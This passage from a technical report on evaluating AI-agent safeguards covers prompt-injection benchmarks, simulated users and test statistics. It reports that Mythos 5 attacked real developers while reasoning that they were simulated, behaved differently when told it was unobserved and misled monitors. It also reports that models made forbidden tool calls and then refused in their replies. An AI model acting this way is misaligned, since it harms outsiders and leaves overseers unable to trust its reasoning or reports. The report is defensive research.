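In AISI's cybersecurity incident of July 2026, Mythos 5 was right that it was in a test but treated outsiders as part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied how it reached this conclusion. They rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and started each run from a "compaction summary", a note of the agent's progress that lets it continue a long task. They then either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it whether continuing would be harmful.

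The researchers edited the summary to make it clearer that the target, the maintainer of a public software project, was a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* lists 16 such clarifications, not counting basic changes such as replacing "personas" with "people". Some removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence that the maintainer was simulated. The attack rate still did not fall, according to The Indian Express.

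Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it still appears to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

The agent made invalid arguments that the targets were simulated, but AISI found none that they were real. If the agent had merely been confused, it should have made both kinds of mistake. AISI calls this behaviour motivated reasoning, meaning that the agent favours conclusions that let it continue with its task. AISI found similar problems in models from other developers, including GPT-6 Astra, though only in cybersecurity evaluations.

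Anthropic found the same bias when it examined the earlier incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from that run without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely than the original agent to see the outputs as evidence of a real system. A detector that reads a run in a fresh context, like the one Williams and colleagues used, may therefore recognise evidence that the working agent explains away.

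Asking the agent is also an imperfect measure. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Does the belief change what the agent does?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that restart a recorded run with altered information. Anthropic did this with the AISI incident in October 2026. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from a point before the attack. When the researchers edited its notes to warn that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell to 13%.

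Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays. Even with explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers, it stopped in only 5%. Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that after several steps, its own progress notes lead the agent to believe its approach is sound.

The fall from 83% to 13% does not measure the effect of belief alone. The warning told the agent that people were real and that it could harm them, which the agent may also have understood as an instruction to stop. AISI's results give this objection some support, because clarifying that the maintainer was real did not lower the attack rate. But AISI's summary already described the plan to attack through the software project, so the difference could instead be due to the agent continuing an existing plan.

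An edit can also fail to change the agent's belief. In the package incident, clearer signs that the situation was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. If it still thought its targets were simulated after the weaker edits, those replays show that the belief was hard to shift, not that it had no effect.

The Claude Opus 4.7 incident suggests another possible cause. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was within the scope of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often. An edit showing that a company is real may work partly by implying that the agent has no permission to attack it.

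A cleaner experiment would vary these messages separately. The bill-paying firm could prepare four versions of the assistant's notes, calling a supplier either real or invented and either mentioning or omitting the damage from a wrong payment. Comparing "real" with "invented" while keeping the warning the same would show the effect of the description alone. To check that the edit worked, the firm should also ask a separate copy of the assistant, at the same point in the run, whether it thinks the supplier is real. This check is imperfect for the reasons above, but without it a null result is hard to interpret.

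### Careful in one test, reckless in another

An agent that recognises a test may be less careful because it thinks its targets are imaginary, or more careful because it thinks researchers are judging its conduct. In the formula, h_T can therefore be higher or lower than h_R, and the tester may not know which.

The second possibility makes improvements hard to interpret. In a simulated version of a misconfigured hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The latter two did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

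Models differed similarly in the replays of the AISI incident. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Low attack rates in a simulation are consistent with either explanation.

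Williams and colleagues provide weaker evidence that awareness matters. Their monitors judged that it had influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations, but the monitors relied on the model's own account of its reasoning, which the Mythos 5 experiments give good reason to distrust.

Testers also have to decide how to treat runs in which an agent acts harmfully while saying that nothing is real. They could exclude these runs, since the agent is right about being in a simulation and harms nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating them as important evidence of alignment failures. Their case is strong, because Mythos 5 used similar reasoning before it acted against real people. That is a reason to investigate the behaviour, but it does not show that the behaviour will be as frequent in deployment as in the simulation.

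### Fewer harmful actions on which to judge a safeguard

If an agent behaves well in a test, its safeguard has few harmful actions to catch. Suppose the firm runs 500 attacks and the payment check misses 20% of fraudulent payments. In real use, the same attacks would lead the assistant to order 100 fraudulent payments, and the check would miss 20. In the trial, the assistant suspects a test and orders only 10, of which the check misses two.

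The measured miss rate is correct, but its 95% interval is now about 6% to 51%, compared with 13% to 29% with 100 payments. The measured attack success rate is also too low, at 0.4% in the test compared with 4% in use. As with an incompetent agent, a developer might credit the check with protection it did not provide.

The actions that remain may also be unrepresentative. Suppose that 80 of the 100 payments are obvious frauds, of which the check misses 10%, and 20 are well disguised, of which it misses 60%. It misses 20 in total, as before. If the assistant recognises the test and refuses every obvious fraud but still falls for the disguised ones, the measured miss rate is 60%, three times the true rate of 20%. This makes the check look worse than it is, but the whole system still looks safer than it is, because the measured attack success rate is 12 in 500, or 2.4%, instead of 4%.

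An agent that acts recklessly in a test produces many harmful actions, which makes the estimate of the miss rate more precise. But these actions may be cruder than those it would attempt outside the test, and easier for the check to catch. The agent may also try harder to get around a block. If the check has an independent 20% chance of missing each attempt, an assistant that tries three times gets at least one payment through in 49% of cases. The check would look much weaker in a test with this assistant than it would be with one that stops after the first refusal.

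### Making the test look real

The measures that make an emulation's data more realistic also remove the most obvious cues that it is a test. Replacing exam-style requests with ordinary ones does too. Simply deleting identifying details is a poor substitute because, as AISI warns, an empty environment can itself suggest a test.

The firm can check its progress by having a detector classify a mix of test and real runs. If the detector labels 90% of the test runs and 5% of the real runs as tests, the test is still easy to recognise. If the two rates are equal, the obvious cues are probably gone, but a more capable agent may still notice cues the detector misses. The detector should read each run only up to the point where the agent chose whether to act, since later events could not have influenced that choice.

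Realism can conflict with safety, because clear instructions about scope and strict network limits help prevent harm to outsiders but may also reveal to the agent that it is in a test. Testers should accept a less realistic test where the agent could reach real people. The Mythos 5 experiments show that an agent may continue even when it has good evidence that its targets are real, so a convincing environment does not replace containment.

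Replay has the best measured results of the methods here, but Williams and colleagues obtained the factor of 2.6 with ChatGPT conversations in which the model wrote only the next reply. An agent that continues for a hundred tool calls has many more chances to notice an inconsistency, such as a website that shows today's date when its files are two months old. Attacks that testers insert into recorded traffic can also reveal the test if their style differs from the surrounding traffic.

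### Testing the safeguard without the agent

A tester can measure the miss rate without depending on the agent's choices. The firm collects a fixed set of harmful payments and gives each one directly to the payment check, along with the records it would normally receive, much as Anthropic tested auto mode on recorded and generated actions. The assistant then cannot reduce the number of cases by behaving well. If the check misses 60 of 300 fraudulent payments, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 25%.

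The measured miss rate depends on which actions are in the set. If the firm writes 300 obvious frauds, it will underestimate the miss rate on disguised ones. It can include payments taken from real incidents, payments from runs in which the assistant showed no sign of suspecting a test, and payments devised by people trying to get past the check. It should report the miss rate for each group separately, because the firm chooses the mix, which may not match what the assistant would attempt in use.

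A fixed set also cannot show how often the assistant attempts a harmful payment or what it does after a block, so the firm still needs runs with the assistant. If the firm does not trust the attempt rate in those runs, it can assume that the assistant attempts one harmful payment in every attack. With a miss rate of 20%, the attack success rate is then at most 20%, provided that the set is representative and the assistant gets only one try. This limit may be far above the true rate, but it does not depend on the assistant behaving the same way in tests and in use.

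A safeguard that is itself a language model can recognise a test even when the agent has been removed. Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitors in the package incident, and a model-based payment check could likewise release a fraudulent payment to "Test Supplier 7" because it concludes that no real money is at stake. The firm should remove such cues from the fixed set too. It should also run the check on the same payments with and without the cues to see whether its verdicts change.

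## The same agent or safeguard measured in several testbeds

Researchers can change one detail of a test, for example by running a payment check on the same payments with and without a suspicious supplier name. They can also make a larger change by moving an agent or safeguard to different tools, users or records and seeing which results still hold. Few have done this, and most of those who did also changed other things.

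### Eight safeguards in three new environments

Many published results for prompt injection safeguards come from AgentDojo, whose tools Debenedetti and colleagues wrote as short program functions. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, tested eight safeguards in environments that other researchers had built to measure ordinary work:

- AppWorld imitates nine consumer apps, including email, shopping and payments, and the agent acts as a personal assistant.
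- VitaBench puts the agent in customer service for food delivery, restaurants and travel, with a language model playing the customer.
- Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and real software in a Docker container.

The first two are simulations and Terminal-Bench is an emulation. To add attacks, Wang and colleagues first record the agent doing a task without any attack. A language model then searches the record for text that an outsider could have written, such as a product description, and chooses a harmful goal. As in the task-tampering benchmark, the goal must be something the text's author has no right to decide. For example, a merchant's product name that changes the customer's delivery address counts as an attack, but an inflated bill from a supplier does not, because suppliers may set the amounts on their own bills. An attacker model writes the hostile text, tries it on the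 agent and revises it for up to 12 rounds. This produced 183 attacks on 107 tasks.

Four of the safeguards also have earlier AgentDojo results: CaMeL, DRIFT, MELON and Meta-SecAlign. MELON runs each step a second time without the user's request. If the agent still proposes similar tool calls, they probably came from hostile text, and MELON stops the run. Meta-SecAlign is a language model trained to ignore instructions in outside content.

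In the table, the first figure is attack success and the second is utility without attacks, unless marked otherwise. The AgentDojo figures for DRIFT come from Ma and colleagues, and the Meta-SecAlign figures come from *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces another benchmark. For MELON, Wang and colleagues summarise the earlier results only in words.

| Safeguard | AgentDojo, earlier results | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
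|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Depends on model and attack | 50.0% / 82.5% | 45.9% / 96.0% | 44.4% / 82.2% |
| CaMeL | Most effective in Ma and colleagues' tests, usually with the largest loss of utility | 0.0% / 33.7% | Incompatible | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% with a fixed attack, 6.4% with generated ones | 22.9% / 70.5% | 18.8% / 83.7% | 8.9% / 68.9% |
| MELON | Near zero, with little loss of utility | 35.4% / 65.1% | 25.9% / 88.5% | 26.7% / 66.7% |
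| Meta-SecAlign | 1.9% / about 80% under attack | 2.1% / 22.9% | 11.8% / 13.6% | Ran out of memory |

DRIFT let through three to nine times as many attacks as it did with AgentDojo's fixed attack, and MELON let through more than a quarter of attacks, up from almost none. Wang and colleagues conclude that no safeguard they tested offers both strong security and strong utility in realistic environments. Their results support this for their own tests, but do not show that realism caused the increase, because the attacks, the models and parts of the safeguards' code changed along with the environment.

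### What else changed

Better attacks explain part of the rise. In AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues raised the success rate against DRIFT by 3.8 percentage points by replacing the fixed attack with generated ones. The rate on AppWorld is about 20 points above the fixed attack's rate, so an effect of the same size would account for about a fifth of the difference. The true share may be larger, because Ma and colleagues' program had to find one text that worked for several user requests, while Wang and colleagues' attacker wrote a separate text for each attack and could see a full record of the agent doing the task.

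Wang and colleagues call their attacks adaptive, but seem to have adapted them to the task and the undefended agent. In their case studies, they run the same finished text against every safeguard. An attacker who revised the text against DRIFT would probably succeed more often.

The attackers' goals also differed. On AppWorld, attacks that altered a call the task already needed, for instance by changing the recipient of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. MELON is weak against altered calls because the agent may not make the call in the run without the user's request, so MELON has nothing to match. DRIFT lists the expected parameters before the agent has read anything, so it leaves blank any value the agent has to look up, such as the account number on an invoice, and does not check it. Neither weakness depends on how realistic the apps are, so attacks with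 the same goals would probably expose both in AgentDojo.

The choice of models also affects the results. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-v4-flash for both the agent and the attacker in their main tests. In AppWorld tests without safeguards, at least 50% of the attacks succeeded when DeepSeek, Kimi K3 or Claude Sonnet 5 wrote them, but only 29% did when GPT-5.6 Luna was the attacker, because it refused to write many of them. Changing the attacker's model therefore changed the success rate by more than 20 percentage points, compared with the 27-point reduction from DRIFT.

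The researchers also had to adapt the safeguards to their own software, with different effects on each:

- DRIFT: they report two departures from the original, both of which make it stricter. These could explain some lost utility but not the extra successful attacks.
- MELON: they left certain outputs out of the second run to reduce false alarms, which may also have let attacks through.
- Meta-SecAlign: they used a version based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They did not test the same Llama model without the safety training, so its low utility may mostly reflect a small model's difficulty with long tasks.
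- CaMeL: they ran it without any security policy, so it could not block a payment with a false recipient.

### Attacks that never arrived

CaMeL and Meta-SecAlign have the lowest attack success rates in the table, largely because the agents often never reached the hostile text. Wang and colleagues report two rates that separate this effect. Let N be the number of attacks, S the number that succeeded and U the number whose text the agent never reached. Then

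net rate = S / N

effective rate = S / (N − U)

The net rate includes the reach term from the four conditions for a successful attack, while the effective rate takes reach as given. For Meta-SecAlign on AppWorld, S is 1, N is 48 and U is 44, so the net rate is 2.1% and the effective rate is 25%. One success in four is far too little data to estimate a rate, but the 2.1% clearly reflects where the agent went more than how well it resists hostile text. On VitaBench, the net rate is 11.8% and the effective rate is 35.7%.

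CaMeL encountered the hostile text in 20 of 48 attacks on AppWorld and in none of the 45 on Terminal-Bench, where it also completed no tasks. Even in those 20 cases, the connecting software could give CaMeL the original data instead of the altered text. The fact that no attack succeeded is therefore weak evidence that CaMeL resists them. The case for its security still rests mostly on its design and on tests in which it did encounter the attacks.

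CaMeL had similar trouble on AgentDyn, where the benchmark's developers measured zero utility and zero attack success for it with every model, according to Ma and colleagues. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. A firm that wants to use CaMeL should expect to write similar policies for its own tools before any test of it is informative.

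### Two benchmarks with the same base model

*AgentDyn* offers a cleaner comparison. It runs five safeguards on both AgentDojo and its own benchmark of 60 user tasks on GitHub, in online shopping and in daily life. Four of the safeguards used GPT-4o, and the fifth, Meta-SecAlign, is itself a model.

Under attack and without a safeguard, GPT-4o completed about half of the tasks on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Adding a safeguard usually raised that share on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn every safeguard added to GPT-4o lowered it substantially. A developer would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions from the two benchmarks about whether these safeguards help an agent under attack finish its work. Since the undefended agent did about equally well on both, AgentDyn's tasks seem to be harder mainly when a safeguard is in place, perhaps because the benchmark emphasises dynamic tasks, where a plan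 made in advance is less useful.

Meta-SecAlign's utility under attack fell from about 80% to 53.4%, and its attack success rose more than fourfold from 1.9%. The attackers' goals differ between the benchmarks, so the rise in attack success does not measure the effect of the environment alone.

### Does the best safeguard stay the best?

Wang and colleagues used the same model, safeguard code and method of generating attacks in all three of their environments, so comparisons among the three are more informative than comparisons with AgentDojo. They tested six safeguards in all three: DRIFT, MELON, PromptArmor, spotlighting, sandwiching and DataSentinel, a detector that checks whether a piece of text disrupts a simple known task.

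All six safeguards lowered attack success in all three environments. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the attacker had revised its texts until they worked on the undefended agent, so almost any change in the agent's behavior could have lowered the rate. Some of the reductions were also tiny. For example, DataSentinel stopped two of the 39 attacks that succeeded on VitaBench without a safeguard.

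The safeguards' rankings by attack success rate were moderately consistent across the three environments. The six safeguards form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair's order between every two environments gives 45 comparisons. Excluding four that involve a tie, the same safeguard had the lower attack success rate in both environments in 30 of 41 comparisons (73%). About half would be expected by chance.

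Eight of the 11 reversals involve spotlighting, which marks tool output as data. It halved attack success on AppWorld and more than halved it on VitaBench, but on Terminal-Bench it lowered the rate only from 44.4% to 37.8%, the worst result of the six. A developer who chose it for an office assistant could not assume it would protect a coding agent.

Chance probably accounts for some of these differences, because each rate comes from a single run of 45 to 85 attacks. DRIFT's 95% interval is about 13% to 37% on AppWorld and 4% to 21% on Terminal-Bench. These intervals overlap, so DRIFT may not work better in one than in the other.

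### A mock in place of the model

A tester can save money by simulating the language model too. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) compared a simulated model with a real one, GPT-4o-mini, as an assistant that reads security logs. Attackers can write text into some log fields, and the assistant may follow instructions in that text. The simulated model is a fixed program, and the researchers calibrated its success rates to earlier publications on prompt injection.

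They compared the two in 48 conditions, which combine four kinds of attack, four safeguards and three tasks. The table gives the results for each task. Its last column, calculated from their data, shows the error of a mock that always predicts that no attack succeeds.

| Task | Correlation between mock and model | Mean error of the mock | Mean error of always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying log entries | 0.22 | 30 points | 13 points |
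| Summarising them | 0.42 | 27 points | 26 points |
| Recommending a response | 0.47 | 22 points | 13 points |

Always predicting zero would have been more accurate than the calibrated mock on all three tasks, although only slightly for summaries. Each correlation is based on 16 conditions, so even the highest has a 95% interval that includes zero.

The mock's largest error was on messages that order the model to ignore its instructions. It predicted that these would succeed 92% of the time against an unprotected classifier, but none did. Such messages had worked well on the older models in the literature. In another condition, the mock predicted a 95% success rate and the model's actual rate was 96%, so a developer who had checked only that condition would have trusted the mock.

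The study covers one real model. A mock calibrated to recent tests of GPT-4o-mini would surely have done better, but a tester who already has those results has less need of a mock.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Scoring alone can cause the largest disagreements. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) scored the same runs twice, once by the agent's final reply, which is all a chatbot test measures, and once by its tool calls.

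The researchers tested six models in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Users asked for forbidden data, often with a trick meant to overcome the model's safety training. Mock tools returned the data, and fixed rules determined which calls were forbidden. The researchers ran every case with a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use, which gave 17,420 usable runs.

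All six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in the reply. Even with the safety prompt, this happened in 219 runs, about 5% of those in which users asked for forbidden data. The most extreme case was GPT-5.2 with the prompt that encouraged tool use, which refused in 266 runs, about 35% of the total, but had also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). A tester who read only the replies would have counted all 266 runs as safe, when only 55 were. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same prompt, only 7.2% of refusals came with a forbidden call, so no single correction factor would convert a score based on replies into one based on tool calls.

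Some of these runs are less contradictory than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply that came after all the tool calls. An agent may have fetched the data, seen what they were and then declined to pass them on. Declining at that point limits the harm if the tool only reads records, but not if it has already sent a payment. The imitation tools also have no permissions, whereas a real database might have rejected some of the calls.

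The measured benefit of a safeguard similarly depends on the scoring. The researchers added a layer that blocks forbidden calls and removes personal details from the tools' output. With the neutral prompt, the layer reduced the share of runs with personal data in the reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the agents attempted a forbidden call. The safeguard would therefore appear useless on a benchmark that counts attempts, but helpful for every model on one that counts leaks.

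The system prompt also changed both the scores and the ranking. Across the three prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 came last with the neutral and safety prompts but second with the prompt that encouraged tool use, apparently because that prompt unexpectedly led it to make fewer calls of every kind. Two testbeds with identical tools can produce results this different if their system prompts differ.

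### Simulated and real users

A simulated user may be more helpful to an agent than a real one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this difference on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline and a shop. They had either 451 paid participants or one of 31 language models play the customer, and kept the agent (GPT-5.2), the 165 tasks, the tools and the scoring rule the same.

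The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the user and in up to 77.8% when language models did. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. These models tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained, whereas a person might begin by asking for help with a return and leave out the order number. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people.

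Training models specifically to imitate users or human conversation changed the direction of the error but did not remove it. Four models that other researchers had trained this way pushed the success rate below the human one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions, since they behaved less like people by most of the study's measures. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

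An average over all tasks can hide errors that cancel out, so the researchers also divided the tasks into five levels of difficulty. They calculated

error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

where n_b is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total, and the two p's are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The best simulator by this measure, GPT-4o, had an error of 9.6 points, and the worst had one of 22. When the researchers compared groups of human participants with each other, the error was 8.1 points. For success rates, then, GPT-4o was nearly as good a substitute for one group of people as another group would have been, even though it wrote quite differently.

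The reverse also happened in a trial on 50 tasks, where the researchers told GPT-5 mini how people behave and asked it to behave the same way. Some features of its messages became more human, but its error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. As with OpenAI's simulated tool replies, looking realistic did not guarantee the right rate.

The scoring rule, which compares the final database with the expected one, was another source of disagreement. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that the rule marked as failures successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. If these shares apply to the 63.6% success rate, the rule and the participants disagreed on nearly half of the conversations, although their overall success rates differ by only about five percentage points.

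This is one of the cleanest comparisons available, but its human side is also partly artificial, because the participants were playing customers and had no money of their own at stake. The study also measures ordinary success, with no attacker or added safeguard. It suggests that a test with simulated users will usually overstate a safeguard's utility, especially if the safeguard asks the user questions, but it did not measure this. It also doesn't show whether an agent that does better than another with simulated users would also do better with people, because the main comparison used only one agent.

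### From a simulated network to an emulated one

Researchers in automated cyber defense faced the same problem before language-model agents were common. For *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) built a simulator and an emulator of computer networks with a common interface. They trained a small neural network to attack simulated networks, then ran it on an emulated one with ten virtual machines, where it reached a machine with sensitive data in 17 steps.

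Connections in the emulation were sometimes unreliable, and attacks sometimes failed for no obvious reason, whereas in the simulator an attack always works if the vulnerable program is running. The agent coped by trying again, though it had not learned to do this. A failed action left its view of the network unchanged, and it usually chose the same action when its view was the same. An agent that changed its plan after every failure might not have coped.

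Janisch and colleagues conclude that their simulation is realistic. One successful run shows that transfer is possible, but does not give a success rate to compare with the simulator's. The common interface also made transfer easier, because the emulator translated real output into the form the agent had seen in training.

### A different log format

*ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without that help. The researchers wrote a record of 11 events on a company network, including five stages of a ransomware attack, and presented it in the formats of three logging systems, Elastic, Splunk and osquery. The events and the scoring stayed the same.

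Two simple rule-based defenders had to detect each stage and name the process responsible, or the machine if no process was responsible. The table shows the share of the five stages that each defender got right. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.8 once in each format.

| Defender | Detected, Elastic and Splunk | Correctly attributed, Elastic and Splunk | Detected, osquery | Correctly attributed, osquery |
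|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one record at a time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Also joins related records | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Elastic and Splunk each keep a process and its network connection in one record, though they use different field names. Osquery puts them in separate rows that share an identifier. With Osquery, the simpler of the two rule-based defenders detected that something was wrong but could not tell which process had caused two of the stages, so it might have shut down the wrong one. A tester who measured only detection, or who used only Elastic and Splunk, would have found no difference between the two defenders.

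The bill-paying firm could have the same problem if its accounting package stored suppliers' names and account numbers in separate tables. A payment check tested on single, complete records might still flag a suspicious payment but link it to the wrong supplier.

The fall from 1.00 to 0.60 is a difference of two events out of five, and the researchers had built one defender without the ability that osquery requires. The experiment explains the failure well but does not show how common such failures are. Claude's result is more worrying because Claude also lost detection, but the result comes from a single run and the researchers do not explain it.

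### What carries over

The table lists the comparisons and the differences that make them harder to interpret.

| Study | What changed | Main result | Other differences and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three environments, compared with earlier AgentDojo results | DRIFT's attack success was 2.6% on AgentDojo and 8.9–22.9% here | Attacks, models and safeguard code also changed; single runs |
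| *AgentDyn* | Benchmark, mostly with the same base model | Safeguards lowered utility under attack on AgentDyn but mostly not on AgentDojo | Tasks and attackers' goals also changed |
| Pandey and Bhujang | Mock or real model | Correlations of 0.22 to 0.47 | One real model; mock based on older results |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Scoring by reply or by tool call | Up to 79% of a model's refusals came with a forbidden call | Imitation tools; refusal scored after the calls |
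| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated or human customers | 63.6% success with people, up to 77.8% with simulators | One main agent; participants played a role; no attacks |
| Janisch and colleagues | Simulated or emulated network | The agent reached its target in the emulation | One run; no rates |
| Barbieri and colleagues | Log format | Attribution fell from 1.00 to 0.60 while detection stayed at 1.00 | 11 events; a weakness built into one defender |

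The direction of a change carries over between testbeds best, at least for attack success. All six safeguards that ran in all three of Wang and colleagues' environments lowered attack success in each one, and OpenAI's replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in forbidden content. Direction is also the easiest result to predict, since a guess is right half the time. It is less reliable for utility, where AgentDojo and AgentDyn gave opposite results.

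Rankings carry over less well between testbeds. The 73% agreement among Wang and colleagues' environments is useful for ruling out a clearly poor safeguard, but not for choosing between two good ones. Rankings seem particularly likely to change when the attacks or the system prompt change. PIGuard's ranking changed with Ma and colleagues' generated attacks, and DeepSeek's changed with a different prompt.

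Absolute rates transfer least well between testbeds. The mock was wrong by 22 to 30 points on average, and DRIFT's attack success rose severalfold outside AgentDojo. The main exception is GPT-4o's performance as a customer, which suggests that a simulated component can give nearly correct rates. But Zhou and colleagues could tell that GPT-4o was a good substitute only because they had also tested people.

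The studies disagree on whether simulation makes an agent look better or worse. Simulated customers were too easy to serve when general-purpose models played them, and too hard when specialised models did. The studies also disagree on whether defenders can still detect an attack when its format changes. The rule-based defenders could, but Claude could not. The NASimEmu run is the most encouraging result about transfer, but it is based on the least data.

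Only four of the seven comparisons change a single component: the customer, the log format, the scoring or the model. None of the four measures how often the same safeguard stops the same attacks on a language-model agent in two environments. *AgentDyn* comes closest, but the attackers' goals differ. All seven compare one test with another, so none measures abstraction error.

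## Choosing and combining testbeds

No testbed gives correct values for every rate, so a tester should decide what to claim before choosing one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to first settle why they are testing and define precisely what they want to measure. That definition also limits what they can conclude from the results.

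The table matches five claims about the bill-paying assistant to testbeds. The ratings for cost, repeatability and danger are rough judgements.

| Claim | Suitable testbed | Cost | Repeatability | Danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule cannot be broken within stated assumptions | Theoretical model, with separate tests of the assumptions | Low for a small model, high if the firm must rebuild software to match it | Exact | None |
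| Version B of a safeguard beats version A | Simulation or emulation, with the same attacks for both | Low to moderate | High | Low if the isolation works |
| The miss rate is below a bound | Harmful actions given directly to the safeguard, with realistic records | Moderate, mostly for writing distinct attacks | High | None if nothing can take effect |
| The safeguard rarely interrupts ordinary users | Replay or shadow testing, then a pilot | Moderate, but the tester needs private records | High for replay, low for a pilot | None for replay, some for a pilot |
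| Harm in deployment is below a bound | Staged release with monitoring and random audits, after the other tests | High | Low | Highest |

As with OpenAI's replays of two models, a fairly crude simulation can be good enough to compare two versions if its errors affect both equally. The errors would affect them differently if version B looked up account names at a bank that the simulation doesn't include.

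When both versions judge the same attacks, only the cases where they disagree show which is better. Suppose versions A and B disagree on 15 of 500 attacks, and B is right in 12 of the 15. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. So the firm can be fairly confident that B is better on attacks like these, even though the versions agree on 97% of them.

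A claim about harm in deployment requires live data. The other tests can show that a small release is reasonable and help identify which failures to monitor.

### A lower attack rate with a worse safeguard

Suppose the firm tests its assistant with imitation tools and then with live test accounts. The numbers in this example are invented. Each row gives the probability that one condition for a successful attack is met, given that the conditions above it were met.

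| Condition | Simulation | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| The hostile text reaches the assistant | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The assistant attempts the payment | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The payment check misses it | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The payment takes effect | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Attack success rate (product) | 4.0% | 2.7% |

The payment check misses three times as many fraudulent payments in live use as in the simulation. The overall rate still fell, because the mail provider's spam filter stopped half of the hostile messages and the bank refused 40% of the payments that got past the check. A developer who looked only at the last row would miss this and conclude that the simulation was slightly pessimistic and that the safeguard works at least as well in live use.

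The check also has a smaller benefit in the live test. Without it, 40% of attacks would succeed in the simulation and 9% in the live test. The check therefore prevents 36 successful attacks per 100 attempts in the simulation but only 6.3 in the live test.

These differences matter when something outside the firm changes. If the thief learns to get past the spam filter and the firm moves to a bank that refuses no payments, the live attack success rate rises to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The simulation's 4% was not a worst case, even though it assumed that every message arrives and every payment takes effect, because its miss rate was too low.

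The firm can avoid this mistake by recording how far each attack got. Out of 1,000 live attacks, about 500 would reach the assistant, 150 would lead to an attempted payment, 45 of those payments would get past the check and 27 would take effect. The firm can also measure each condition in the cheapest adequate testbed and multiply the results, as long as the fraudulent payments it gives to the check resemble those the assistant actually attempts. But if it estimates the four values separately, each with a relative standard error of 10%, the product has a relative standard error of about 20%.

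### How many trials a bound needs

The 3/n rule comes from the chance that a safeguard with miss rate p stops all of n independent attacks, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the firm needs about 3,000 trials with no misses. The table gives the approximate number of trials for other bounds and for tests with one or two misses.

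| Upper limit on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |

A trial of the payment check is a fraudulent payment that reaches it, not an email that the thief sends. In the invented live test, only 15% of attacks led to an attempted payment, so 3,000 trials would take 20,000 live attacks. In the simulation, they would take 7,500 simulated attacks. If the firm submits fraudulent payments directly to the check, it needs only 3,000.

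The firm must also choose the attacks before it sees the results. If the check misses the 800th payment, the developer may fix the fault and run the same 3,000 payments again. A perfect score on the second run would not support the bound, because the developer has adapted the check to one of the attacks, so the firm needs new attacks for the final test.

### Why thirty versions of one scam are not thirty trials

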